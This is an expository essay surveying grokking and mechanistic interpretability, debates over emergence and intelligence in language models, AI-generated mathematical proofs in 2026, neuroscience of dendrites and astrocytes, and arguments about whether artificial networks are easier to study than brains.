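In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described small networks that learned their training examples perfectly but did no better than chance on new ones. When the researchers kept training, accuracy on the new examples eventually rose sharply, in some cases to nearly 100%. They called this "grokking", after a word for deep understanding in a Robert Heinlein novel. It is also known as delayed generalisation.

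In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what a neural network had learned when trained on addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. Hours on a clock work the same way, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. In training, the network saw the answers to only 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It memorised those answers at first, but later used a method that works for every pair.

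The method treats each number as a position on a circle. The network turns the number a into the angle wa, where w is a fixed step, and represents the angle by its cosine and sine. It does the same with b. It then combines the two angles with a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

A similar formula gives the sine. The network then scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)). This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

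The same method can find 3 + 4 modulo 5. Five steps must make a full circle, so w is 72 degrees.

| Possible answer c | 3 + 4 − c | Angle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 504°, the same as 144° | −0.81 |
| 1 | 6 | 432°, the same as 72° | 0.31 |
| 2 | 5 | 360°, the same as 0° | 1.00 |
| 3 | 4 | 288° | 0.31 |
| 4 | 3 | 216° | −0.81 |

The answer is 2, which is indeed what remains when 7 is divided by 5.

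With 113 positions on the circle, the best wrong answer scores 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's 1. The network therefore used five different step sizes and added up the scores. A wrong answer that scores almost 1 with one step size scores much lower with others. Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the network relied on these five. When they erased them from its activations, its answers were no better than chance, while erasing all the other step sizes slightly improved its performance.

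They also tracked the method during training and found that it began to form long before accuracy on new pairs rose, while the memorised answers still dominated the output. The training procedure penalised large weights, which gradually removed the memorised answers because they required larger weights than the general method. Accuracy on new pairs rose sharply only after this, so in this case the sudden improvement came from a gradual change inside the network.

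Havlík regards grokking as a transition from memorising to understanding, and as evidence against calling such networks "stochastic parrots", a phrase for systems that merely repeat patterns of words. The modular addition network supports this view, at least if understanding means having a general method. But Havlík doubts that anyone could deduce a network's ability to generalise from a detailed description of its units, even in principle. Nanda and colleagues did more or less that, since their cosine formula explains why the network correctly adds pairs that were not in its training data. It is unclear whether anyone can do the same for a large language model. Havlík cites a 2025 study that found delayed generalisation while a large language model was being trained, at different times for different subjects, but the study did not reduce the model's knowledge to a formula.

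### The board inside Othello-GPT

The addition network learned a single task that mathematicians already understood. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues used a task closer to language. They trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, in which a player captures a line of the opponent's discs by trapping it between two of their own. The lists contained only the names of the squares in the order of play, without the rules or any description of the board.

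Li and colleagues' model learned to predict legal Othello moves very accurately, including in games it had not seen. They then trained a second, small network to identify what was on each square from the model's activations, and it was nearly always right. When they altered the activations to change the colour of a disc, the model's move predictions mostly changed to fit the new position.

Othello-GPT's internal board looks like a good example of a simpler internal description. Different orders of play can lead to the same position, and a player who knows the position can forget how it came about. Krakauer and colleagues count Othello-GPT as a possible case of emergence for this reason, but they cite a later study that described its internal board as a large "bag of heuristics". On that view, the model works out which discs turn over by using many narrow rules, each correct for certain squares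 in certain circumstances, rather than a general procedure.

Krakauer and colleagues also think there is only weak evidence that the model uses its board to predict moves. The experiments that altered the model's activations are evidence that it does, but they don't resolve the objection about heuristics. A collection of separate rules could produce a board that is correct in nearly every position, and the model could still use that board to choose moves. Reading the board shows what the model represents, but researchers have to trace how the model updates the board to learn whether it found a compact procedure, as the addition network did.

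### Two standards for emergence

Krakauer and colleagues think emergence differs from mere surprise in having a compact internal description. Engineers can build a bridge without using quantum mechanics and predict the flow of water from its mass and pressure without tracking molecules. In each case, a few large-scale quantities predict what will happen, and once we know them, the details add almost nothing. For a language model, the details are its weights and activations. To show that an ability is emergent, researchers would have to find a smaller set of internal quantities that explains it, which test scores cannot provide, however abruptly or surprisingly they change.

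Krakauer and colleagues have a further reason for demanding this of trained networks. When water freezes or quartz forms, simple and nearly identical parts produce order without instructions from outside, which they call "knowledge-out" emergence. Brains, economies and language models are "knowledge-in" systems, which absorb a great deal of structure from a complicated environment. Training adjusts each weight of a language model separately to match human writing. If that writing contains most of what people know about the world, the model might acquire an ability simply by copying more detail from it. In the extreme case, it would represent every regularity in its environment separately, with no simpler description of any of them.

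Under this distinction, trained or evolved systems can still show emergence. A flock of birds is a knowledge-in system because evolution shaped the birds, but a few rules about keeping close and avoiding collisions explain how the flock moves. A network that had only copied details would be more like a very large program. Berti and colleagues adopt the same standard and note that most of Wei's 137 abilities have not yet been tested against it.

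Krakauer and colleagues then distinguish intelligence from capability. A calculator is very capable, but we do not call it intelligent, because it cannot recognise what two of its functions have in common or adapt one of them to a new purpose. Gifted mathematicians are often bad at sums but good at analogies. Physicists, for instance, have used the inverse square law, under which an effect weakens with the square of the distance, for gravity, electric forces, light and sound. Krakauer and colleagues define intelligence as learning and solving problems quickly, with little energy, using a few ideas that are easy to adapt. They suspect that a language model instead does more by using more resources. They quote researchers at Anthropic who could describe a model's workings faithfully only with an "overwhelmingly large causal graph", even for simple cases.

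Krakauer and colleagues take their best example of human efficiency from a memory experiment. Monkeys and people can both learn two sets of pairings between arbitrary symbols by trial and error, and groups of their neurons come to represent which set applies. But a person can reach the same neural state within minutes of hearing an explanation. The researchers wrote in 2025 that nobody had shown this in a language model. Language models do follow new instructions at once, but it remains to be shown whether an instruction reorganises their internal representations in a comparable way.

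Havlík sets a lower standard, holding that a trained network is emergent in the same sense as many systems in physics, chemistry and biology, because its units interact in nonlinear ways and together produce an ability that none of them has. Physicists discovered laws relating the pressure, volume and temperature of gases before they could explain those laws by molecules, and Havlík expects the science of networks to develop similarly. Sheng Lu and colleagues found that several older models did little better than guess on most of 22 tasks unless the prompt contained worked examples. Havlík argues that an ability can belong to the model even if it depends on the prompt, because a network without an input is just a store of numbers, and the input is therefore always part of what produces the ability.

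On the broad definition of emergence, Havlík is right, and Krakauer and colleagues can accept this. But even a three-unit network that computes XOR is emergent in that sense, so meeting the broad definition tells us little about intelligence. The stricter standard is more informative. Block's imaginary lookup machine stores every conversation separately, and the stricter standard suggests that it lacks a shorter description of any of them.

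Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a few mathematical laws already capture important features of training, such as how performance improves with network size and the amount of data. They compare these laws to early laws of physics, such as Boyle's law for gases. The laws are good evidence that training can be described coarsely, without tracking individual weights. But they describe a network's average performance, not how it solves any particular problem, so they do not meet the demand that Krakauer and colleagues make for each ability.

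### AI's proofs of 2026

In 2025, Krakauer and colleagues could reasonably say that nobody had conclusively shown that language models' abilities were new and general rather than products of memorised text or shortcuts. Unsolved mathematical problems have since provided a much harder test, because a model cannot have memorised a solution that nobody had found.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine reports that the model used ideas from a distant area of mathematics, and that human mathematicians substantially improved on its result within weeks. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 more results. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) singles out a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked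 on for as long as he had known her.

That conjecture concerns large systems of equations of the form x − y = b, in modular arithmetic like that of the addition network. The conjecture is that finding values that satisfy just 1% of the equations is NP-hard, even when some choice of values satisfies 99% of them. A fast general method for finding such values would therefore also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that seem intractable. Earlier attempts at a proof relied on known codes, which store data redundantly so that a few spot checks will reveal errors, but the AI proof uses a new code. Moshkovitz called it "some alien craziness" and found the paper impossible to read without help from an AI.

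By the end of October she understood the proof much better, after studying it with other experts and with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. In a talk announcement on Aaronson's blog (Aaronson 2026, *More podcasts, conversations, talks*), she summed up the main innovation as "Hadamard with a noise test". Earlier attempts had already used the Hadamard code, among others. So the proof contained an idea that an expert could state in a few words, even though the model had not expressed it that way.

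These results count against the comparison with calculators. A calculator does not adapt a known code to get round an obstacle that had stopped specialists for years, or apply ideas from one branch of mathematics to another. The results also span several areas, and Aaronson's list includes quantum computing, matching algorithms, and a method of multiplying matrices that has nothing in common with the earlier record holders. If we define intelligence by what a system can learn and solve, these results are strong evidence of it. They also weaken the claim that models cannot reason by analogy, which was the most important part of the contrast between capability and intelligence.

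Krakauer and colleagues define intelligence partly by what happens inside a system. They expected models to outdo people at many tasks, as calculators already do, and suggested that models would be extraordinarily useful for problems that need brute force. A model's proof therefore does not refute the contrast they draw, because researchers cannot tell from the proof whether the model reached it through a few adaptable ideas or an enormous number of trials. To find out, they would have to identify the internal mechanism behind the proof, as Nanda and colleagues did for addition.

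The year's most famous result is harder to credit to a model alone. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns how closely the prime numbers follow a simple statistical pattern. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the proof is correct, after several independent programs checked it. But Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that Alpöge guided Claude over months, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. The October results are therefore better evidence of what a model can do without an expert's help, even if the Riemann hypothesis matters more to mathematicians.

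### Failures on easy questions

An intelligent system should also be able to apply what it knows when the details change. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each group of four questions tested one skill in slightly different ways. Each of eighteen models answered every question six times.

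The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times over, or sixteen right answers in a row. The average for these five models was 86%. All-or-nothing scoring again makes a small weakness look large. But if errors were entirely random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get sixteen in a row only about 61% of the time. The models did better because their errors clustered on certain questions.

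When one of the twelve best models made any error in a group of four questions, it usually got only one question wrong and answered the other three correctly every time. A model that could not count objects at all should have failed all four counting questions. It seems that the models usually had the skill but failed because of some detail in a particular question. One would expect this pattern from a bag of heuristics, and it gives some support to the worry that the models' abilities are less general than they look. In 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a puzzle that Kelly and colleagues had changed.

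However, about 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image, for instance by miscounting objects or mistaking a direction. More reasoning did little to help with these errors. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its consistency score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. A person with poor eyesight can be a good mathematician, so weak perception alone is little evidence of how well a model can reason.

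People did less well on the test than its title suggests. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had answered wrong in their trials, and they kept a group of questions only if at least three of four people had answered its original question correctly. Even so, individual people got 9% of those original questions wrong. Across all the candidate questions, people did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and much better at counting objects and reading text in pictures, where the models did poorly. Three of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that had never happened. Nobody asked people the same question six times, so we do not know how consistent they would have been. The test shows that models are unreliable in ways that people are not, but it does not show that models lack general ability.

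### Economy of means

None of this shows whether the models do more with less. The Riemann proof at first seemed a clear example of the opposite. It filled 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check, and Alpöge released no human-readable version. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first said the written paper was more than 250,000 pages long, then admitted that he had been joking and that it was about 60,000. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can explain and rebuild the ideas themselves, which he thinks will probably take years.

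Much of the proof's length was unnecessary. The technology writer Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that volunteers using automatic tools to delete unused code could remove only about 8% of the code. Within a week of the original release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had rewritten the proof with Claude's help in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. They also produced a longer version with explanations for human readers. A model can evidently help to shorten a proof as well as to write a very long one, though here people asked it to shorten the proof.

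But a short proof can come from a very wasteful search, and Krakauer and colleagues care about the search. The amount of reasoning a model writes before answering is a slightly better guide to that. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, Gemini 4 Neon wrote almost 10,000 tokens of reasoning per question on average, while people typically needed a minute or so. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was more consistent than any other model and wrote only about 200, although companies count these tokens differently. A reliable answer therefore does not always require long reasoning. However, token counts leave out the model's size and energy use, which were a large part of the original complaint.

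## Biological experiments on what brains use besides electrical signals

Artificial networks borrow one idea from the brain, that cells add up electrical signals and pass on the result. Neurons can also do things that a standard artificial unit cannot, and the brain contains chemicals and other cells that work in different ways. People who say that thoughts are just patterns in electrical signals assume that these differences don't matter. If intelligence depends on them, today's networks resemble brains less than the word "neural" suggests, and a complete record of a brain's electrical spikes would not explain what it can do.

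### What one neuron can compute

A neuron receives most of its inputs on its dendrites, the thin branches that lead to the cell body. *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (Gidon et al., 2020) reports that dendrites in living tissue samples from the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, produce their own calcium-dependent spikes. Ordinary spikes are all-or-nothing, but these were largest when the input just reached the threshold and shrank as the input grew stronger.

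This lets a dendrite compute XOR, the "exactly one of two" function that a single threshold unit cannot manage. One input can produce a large spike, while two together overshoot and produce a small one. Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, give a rule for this effect. In their model the dendrite rests at −75 millivolts and has a threshold of −36. If its voltage is v when a calcium spike starts, the model multiplies the current behind the spike by

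K = exp(−(v + 36) / 11.7)

K is 1 at the threshold. It falls to 0.43 if the dendrite is 10 millivolts above the threshold, and to 0.18 at 20 millivolts above.

Gidon and colleagues showed XOR in a computer model, not in a living neuron. They measured the calcium spikes and added them to a model neuron, whose dendrite then computed XOR. According to the review *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, the model's cell body fired when either input or both were on, so the neuron as a whole did not pass on the XOR answer. Li and colleagues got XOR from the output of a whole simulated neuron, and repeated this with three cell shapes, but it worked only when the inputs arrived at scattered times and failed when they all arrived at once. According to ECN Berlin, Matthew Larkum, who worked on the original study, told reporters that nobody yet knew how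 these dendrites operate when the whole brain is active, or whether other species have them.

Even if living brains use this trick, it is still computation. An artificial unit with two weights of 1 could compute XOR by itself if its function f gave 1 for a total of 1 and 0 for a total of 0 or 2. Engineers can also compute XOR with three ordinary units.

David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tried to measure how large an artificial neural network must be to match one biological neuron. They trained networks to predict the output of a detailed simulation of a rat cortical neuron, millisecond by millisecond, from its inputs. *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021) reports that this took five to eight layers. Most of these networks had about 1,000 units, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021). They needed this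 many layers largely because of NMDA receptors, channels that open fully only if the neurotransmitter arrives when the voltage is already raised, so the effect of one input depends on its neighbours. When these receptors were removed from the simulation, a network with one layer between input and output was enough.

London warned that the result does not make a neuron 1,000 times as complex as a unit. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) showed why in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, by matching the same simulated neuron with a different kind of network. Their network kept a small set of internal values that faded over time, much as a neuron's voltage does, and one version grouped neighbouring synapses into branches. Both teams required that a network, given one millisecond with a spike and one without, rate the first as more likely to contain a spike 99.1% of the time.

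| Network | Adjustable numbers needed |
|---|---|
| The layered network of Beniaguev's team | About 10 million |
| A standard network with memory | 266,000 |
| The fading-memory network | 53,000 |
| The same with synapses grouped into branches | 8,000 |

The simulated neuron has 1,278 inputs, so a single artificial unit with the same number would have 1,279 adjustable numbers, counting its bias. By this measure the neuron is about six times as complicated as the unit, although the unit also has no memory of earlier inputs. The first estimate was in the millions mostly because that network's design was poorly suited to the job. All these figures compare one model with another. A real neuron may be more complex than its simulation, and nobody can yet record all of its inputs and outputs.

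Lynn (2026), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, used recordings of living brains to test how well a single artificial unit could predict whether a neuron was active from the activity of other neurons at the same moment. For 1,485 neurons in a mouse's hippocampus, a region important for memory, such units explained over 90% of a typical neuron's variability using 214 inputs. They explained 91% in the mouse's visual cortex and 62% in the worm *C. elegans*. Such a unit can't explain any of the activity of a neuron that computes XOR from its inputs, so Lynn takes the result as evidence that most neurons act like simple units.

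However, the method can choose any recorded neuron as an input, even one that isn't connected to the neuron it is modeling. If two neurons both compute XOR from the same signals, each one's activity predicts the other's, so a simple unit will fit either one without computing XOR itself. The hippocampus recording also divided time into 30-millisecond steps, which are too coarse to test the precise timing that Beniaguev's team reproduced. Lynn's results are good evidence that a simple formula can describe the activity of a population of neurons, but weaker evidence about what goes on inside each one.

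### Chemicals that change what a circuit does

Neurons also release neuromodulators, chemicals that spread beyond a single synapse and change how other cells respond. Examples include dopamine, serotonin, norepinephrine and many neuropeptides, which are short chains of amino acids. Eve Marder and others removed the cluster of about 30 neurons that controls a crab's stomach and added different modulators to it. The same cells, with the same connections, produced different rhythms. In *C. elegans*, neuromodulators also help explain why measured signals don't simply follow the wiring.

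Neuromodulators can act through glia, the brain's other main class of cells besides neurons. Biologists long thought that glia only fed and supported neurons. Star-shaped glia called astrocytes do not fire spikes, but their internal calcium levels rise and fall, and one astrocyte can touch thousands of synapses.

Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, worked out what such cells do when a young zebrafish gives up. They held each fish in jelly with its tail free and projected moving stripes beneath it. Normally the stripes moved as if each flick of the tail carried the fish forward. When the researchers switched this feedback off, the fish struggled harder, then stopped swimming for tens of seconds.

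Norepinephrine drives both stages. It quickly excites the circuits for swimming, and more slowly raises calcium in astroglia, the fish's version of astrocytes. The astroglia release the energy carrier ATP, and enzymes outside the cells turn it into adenosine, which excites neurons that suppress swimming. When Chen and colleagues gave only the astroglia a pump that removes calcium, the fish spent less time passive after giving up. Caffeine, which blocks adenosine receptors, also made the fish less likely to give up, but did not affect the struggling. When the researchers stopped the neurons from firing and activated the astroglia directly, ATP still rose, so the astroglia did not need neurons to fire in order to send their signal.

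These experiments suggest that glia do more than support neurons. Experiments in other animals gave similar results. Lefton and colleagues (2026) report that norepinephrine no longer changed synapses after they deleted its receptors from astrocytes or silenced the astrocytes in any of three other ways (*Data from: Norepinephrine signals through astrocytes to modulate synapses*). The Transmitter's *Astrocytes sense neuromodulators to orchestrate neuronal activity and shape behavior* describes how, in fly larvae, astrocytes that had become more sensitive to dopamine increased the activity of dopamine neurons, which helps a larva turn over when it is on its side.

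Giving up and turning over are modest examples of intelligence. Memory is closer to the capacity to learn. In *The astrocytic ensemble acts as a multiday trace to stabilize memory*, Dewa, Kaseda and colleagues (2025) found that astrocytes affect memory in mice. They gave mice three electric shocks in a box and put them back in it a day later. Mice that remember the shocks freeze. Using a genetic label for recently active cells, the researchers found that the shocks activated few astrocytes but the return to the box activated many, especially in the amygdala, a region involved in fear. In the day between, astrocytes there had made more receptors for norepinephrine, which prepared them to respond.

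Dewa and colleagues then silenced the astrocytes that had responded. The mice froze as usual on their first return to the box but less than usual on their second. In other mice, the researchers gave the astrocytes extra receptors. After a single shock, these mice froze more than normal on their second return. After three shocks, they also froze more in a different box, where nothing had happened to them. The astrocytes seem to control how stable a memory becomes after recall. Dewa and colleagues doubt that astrocytes store what the mouse remembers, because silencing them left the first recall intact.

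A newer study suggests astrocytes may carry more specific information. Ryan Senne, Steve Ramirez and colleagues at Boston University found that waves of calcium passed through a mouse's astrocytes in a certain order as the mouse formed a fear memory (Hunterton, 2026, *Your brain's support cells keep their own time*). The same waves returned when the mouse went back to the place where it formed the memory, but not when it went somewhere new. However, the waves may accompany the memory without contributing to it. A lack of tools has held back attempts to prove that astrocytes play a part in recall, according to The Transmitter's *Are parts of the memory trace found in the ‘astroengram?’* (2026).

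### What electrical signals can do alone

Brain implants provide the best evidence for the electrical picture. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues reported on a man whose speech had become very hard to understand because of motor neurone disease. They placed 256 electrodes in the part of his cortex that controls speech, and a computer turned the signals into text as he tried to talk. It got 97.5% of the words right, using a vocabulary of 125,000. A language model helped by favouring likely sentences, but the information about what he wanted to say came from the electrical signals.

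Cochlear implants divide sound into bands of pitch and stimulate the auditory nerve with at most about two dozen electrodes. The electrodes supply no neuromodulators or neuropeptides, but many deaf people who use an implant can follow speech without reading lips.

So spikes carry enough information to identify a sentence that someone is trying to say, and to let someone else understand one. But in both cases a living brain, with its usual chemistry, still has to produce or interpret the spikes. People with a new cochlear implant often need months to learn to make sense of what they hear, and that learning happens in the brain rather than in the implant. Researchers can likewise decode a whole sentence from spikes without finding out how the speaker thinks.

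To repair the main artery near the heart, surgeons sometimes cool a patient to around 18°C and stop the blood flow for perhaps half an hour. Electrodes on the scalp then pick up no brain activity. Patients generally wake up knowing who they are and what they knew before, although a memory that existed only as a continuing pattern of spikes would have been lost. They can have problems with memory or concentration afterwards, particularly after a long operation.

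Scalp electrodes would miss a few scattered cells that kept firing, but it is hard to believe that these could preserve a lifetime's knowledge. Lasting knowledge must be stored mainly in something that survives the electrical silence, such as the connections between neurons and the number of receptors at each synapse. Similarly, a language model's activations disappear when the computer is switched off, but its weights remain on the disk. "Patterns in electrical signals" is therefore a poor description of knowledge, though it may be a fair description of thinking. We cannot tell from the cooling whether neurons alone hold this knowledge, because astrocytes and their receptors survive it too.

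### Is the material part of the computation?

Someone who believes that intelligence arises from computation can accept all of this and add to the list of signals. On this reading, the zebrafish's astroglia follow a rule that can be stated without mentioning ATP: try harder at first, and stop if trying keeps failing. A computer could follow the same rule. Neuroscientists are already building models of how astrocytes influence neurons, as Marja-Leena Linne discusses in The Transmitter's *What do astrocytes do, and how can they be modeled?* (2026). Ingrid Wickelgren suggests in Quanta Magazine's *Once Thought To Support Neurons, Astrocytes Turn Out To Be in Charge* (2026) that a model made only of neurons would be incomplete, but on the computational view, a bigger model would fix that.

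The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru developed biological computationalism as a theory of consciousness. They present it as a middle way between functionalism and biological naturalism, which Seth defends in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. In a talk on their paper, *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, Milinkovic argues that what the brain computes cannot be separated from what it is made of. Engineers build computers with a fixed set of instructions that separates the program from the circuits, so the same program can run on different chips. He argues that brains have no such separation. Energy is scarce in the brain, and he thinks keeping the levels apart would use too much of it, so events in single cells, groups of cells and the whole brain all shape one another. Brains also mix spikes with continuous quantities. Some neurons never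 spike, and instead pass on a smoothly varying voltage that can carry more information per second while using less energy.

The biology is sound, but it does not establish the conclusion. Scarce energy may explain why evolution mixed the levels together, but this does not show that a machine with plenty of energy must do the same. Milinkovic points out that a digital computer can only approximate a continuous voltage, but Chalmers's reply about noise in the brain applies here too. The SelfAwarePatterns blog post *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) raises another difficulty, which it credits to a neuroscientist, by asking why the conclusion should hold for consciousness when it does not hold for other things the body does, such as controlling movement.

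The same question arises for intelligence, and it already has a partial answer. The AI systems that proved new theorems in 2026 ran on ordinary chips, which separate program from circuit in the way Milinkovic describes. So a system can solve very hard problems without mixing the levels as a brain does. The brain's own way of being intelligent may still depend on its material, and it might be impossible to reproduce in a computer.

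Researchers could replace a living part of a brain with a computed one and see whether the animal still learns. Zebrafish would be good animals to start with. Researchers could block calcium in the astroglia, as Chen and colleagues did, and measure norepinephrine with a fluorescent sensor. A computer would then calculate when healthy astroglia would have released ATP, and trigger a flash of light to free ATP from an inactive form already in the brain. Chen and colleagues used ultraviolet light to free the ATP, and that light alone eventually makes fish give up, so a control group would need the flash without the ATP. If the treated fish gave up when healthy fish would, including in situations not used to write the program, the astroglia's part in the decision would not depend on what astroglia are made of.

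To test intelligence, researchers would need to make the same kind of replacement in an animal that can learn more, such as a mouse whose memory astrocytes they had silenced. They would then compare how quickly it and untreated mice learned new tasks. One failure would prove little, because the program might have left out a signal. If the gap in learning speed closed as researchers added the missing signals, the result would support the longer list. Milinkovic and Aru's view, extended to intelligence, predicts that some of the gap would remain however many signals the program included.

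## The argument that artificial networks are easier to inspect

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, works on interpretability, which is research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by what happens inside it. He thinks his job is much easier than a neuroscientist's, partly because artificial networks are easier to alter. To learn what astroglia do in a zebrafish, Chen and colleagues had to engineer fish whose cells made an extra pump, whereas anyone who has an artificial network's weights can silence a unit by setting a number to zero. Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists six advantages of studying artificial networks.

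### Six advantages over neuroscience

First, artificial networks are easier to record from than brains. A neuroscientist can record only some of a brain's neurons, for a limited number of stimuli. A researcher can record every unit in an artificial network for millions of images, without noise, and return to exactly the same units the next day.

The second reason is that researchers know an artificial network's weights. These give the strength of each connection and whether it excites or inhibits, which even a complete map of the connections between a brain's neurons would leave out.

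The third comes from the way convolutional networks, a common design for images, reuse weights. An edge looks much the same anywhere in a picture, so the network detects it with the same set of weights at every position. With 100 by 100 positions, the network has 10,000 copies of the edge detector, and a researcher who understands one copy understands them all. Olah puts the human primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process what the eyes see, at about 150 million neurons. He counts only about 1,000 distinct units in the early layers of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, so researchers can study every one.

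This comparison somewhat favors the network, because it counts only the network's distinct units but every neuron in the visual cortex. If each of the 1,000 units had 10,000 copies, the network would have 10 million units, and the visual cortex would have 15 times as many neurons, not 150,000 times as many. But the copies are identical, whereas neurons that do similar jobs each have their own connections, and researchers can't assume that those neurons are identical.

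The fourth advantage is that researchers can create an input from scratch to show what drives a unit. The fifth is that they can change any part of the network, down to a single weight. The sixth is that everyone can study the same network. Neuroscientists who find an interesting neuron soon lose access to it, and other laboratories can't study it at all, but Olah and his colleagues all knew that unit 447 in a certain layer of InceptionV1 detected cars. Olah also notes that he doesn't have to weigh an experiment's benefits against an animal's suffering, though he thinks people should consider whether artificial networks might one day deserve moral concern too.

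### From image networks to language models

Olah wrote this list about image networks, and language models are much larger. Researchers can still record all their units, but doing so on a large scale now takes a great deal of storage. In December 2025 Google DeepMind released tools for looking inside its Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), making these tools involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, enough to fill 110,000 one-terabyte drives. No one can record a model's response to every input, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁵⁶ possible texts of just twelve tokens.

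Language models also share weights, since they apply the same ones at every position in a text, but this no longer leaves few enough parts to study one by one. Dario Amodei (2025), in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, recalls that when he, Olah and others at Anthropic turned to language models, they found some units with a clear meaning, but most responded to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. They attributed this to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by letting features share units. (A feature is a property of the input that the network represents.)

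To separate the features, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Anthropic found over 30 million features this way in one medium-sized model, and Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more. A person who spent one minute on each of the 30 million would need about 250 working years. Anthropic therefore uses an AI system to label them, which solves the labour problem but means somebody has to check the labels.

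Having a network's weights also helps less than one might expect. Olah compares them to a compiled computer program in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. A programmer may write "price × quantity", but the compiled version contains only instructions to fetch two numbers from certain locations and multiply them. The machine can run these instructions without the names that made the original program readable.

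AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* suggests that it may be impossible to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to understand. At two bytes per weight, such a model has 500 billion weights, and reading one per second would take almost 16,000 years. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies to skeptics that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be much easier to understand than living things. But engineers design only the training procedure, which then finds its own solution, and Amodei compares the process to growing a plant. Potts's argument is a good reason to expect that experiments on networks will be easy, but it gives less support for expecting short explanations.

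Olah still defended the comparison in 2026, when he told a conference of neuroscientists that language models are easier to study than brains, and that people who cannot work out the models probably cannot work out brains either. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a neuroscientist's account of the conference, agrees with him on both points but reports that the audience reacted badly to the talk. One reason it gives is that many researchers who remain in neuroscience want to understand animals and brains rather than intelligent systems in general. An easier system is useful to them only if what they learn from it also holds for brains.

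### What optimised inputs can show

Olah considered made-to-order inputs especially valuable because they help to separate causes from coincidences. A unit that responds to photographs of dogs might be detecting a whole head, an ear, or something that often appears near dogs. To find out, researchers start with random noise and repeatedly adjust the image x to raise the unit's activation, a:

new x = x + η × ∂a/∂x

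This resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. Olah reasons that if a complete dog's head appears, the unit must detect whole heads, because everything in the image is there to make the unit respond more. He notes an important caveat about the constraints researchers impose to make such images look more natural.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that these images can mislead. They built a unit that responded to feathers in photographs, but optimising an image for it produced a picture of a doughnut. They connected the unit to two existing ones, one for feathers and one for doughnuts, and added a small classifier that told photographs from optimised images. The classifier let through the feather signal for photographs and the doughnut signal for optimised images. A variation of this method produced the Mona Lisa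 instead. When they disguised every unit in the network's last layer, its accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Few people would tamper with a network like this, so the test of an ordinary InceptionV1 matters more. Each unit in its last layer stands for a known category, such as a type of cat. If an optimised image shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the earlier layers as photographs of cats do. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the activations for optimised images were about as different from those for cat photographs as the activations for photographs of unrelated things were. They became more similar only in the last third.

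So an optimised image does contain something that drives the unit, as Olah said, but it may activate the unit through a different path in the network than photographs do. Geirhos and colleagues also proved that even a perfect optimised image reveals little about how the unit responds to other inputs. Suppose two units each take a number x between 0 and 1 as input, and their activations are x¹⁰ and x⁰·¹. Both activations are lowest at 0 and highest at 1, so optimisation gives the same result for both units. But when x is 0.5, the first unit's activation is about 0.001 and the second's is about 0.93.

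The proof concerns what researchers can guarantee when they know little about a unit in advance, and real units may be easier to interpret than it implies. Researchers can also look at how a unit responds to ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using both photographs and optimised images, with the optimised images used to suggest ideas but not to confirm them.

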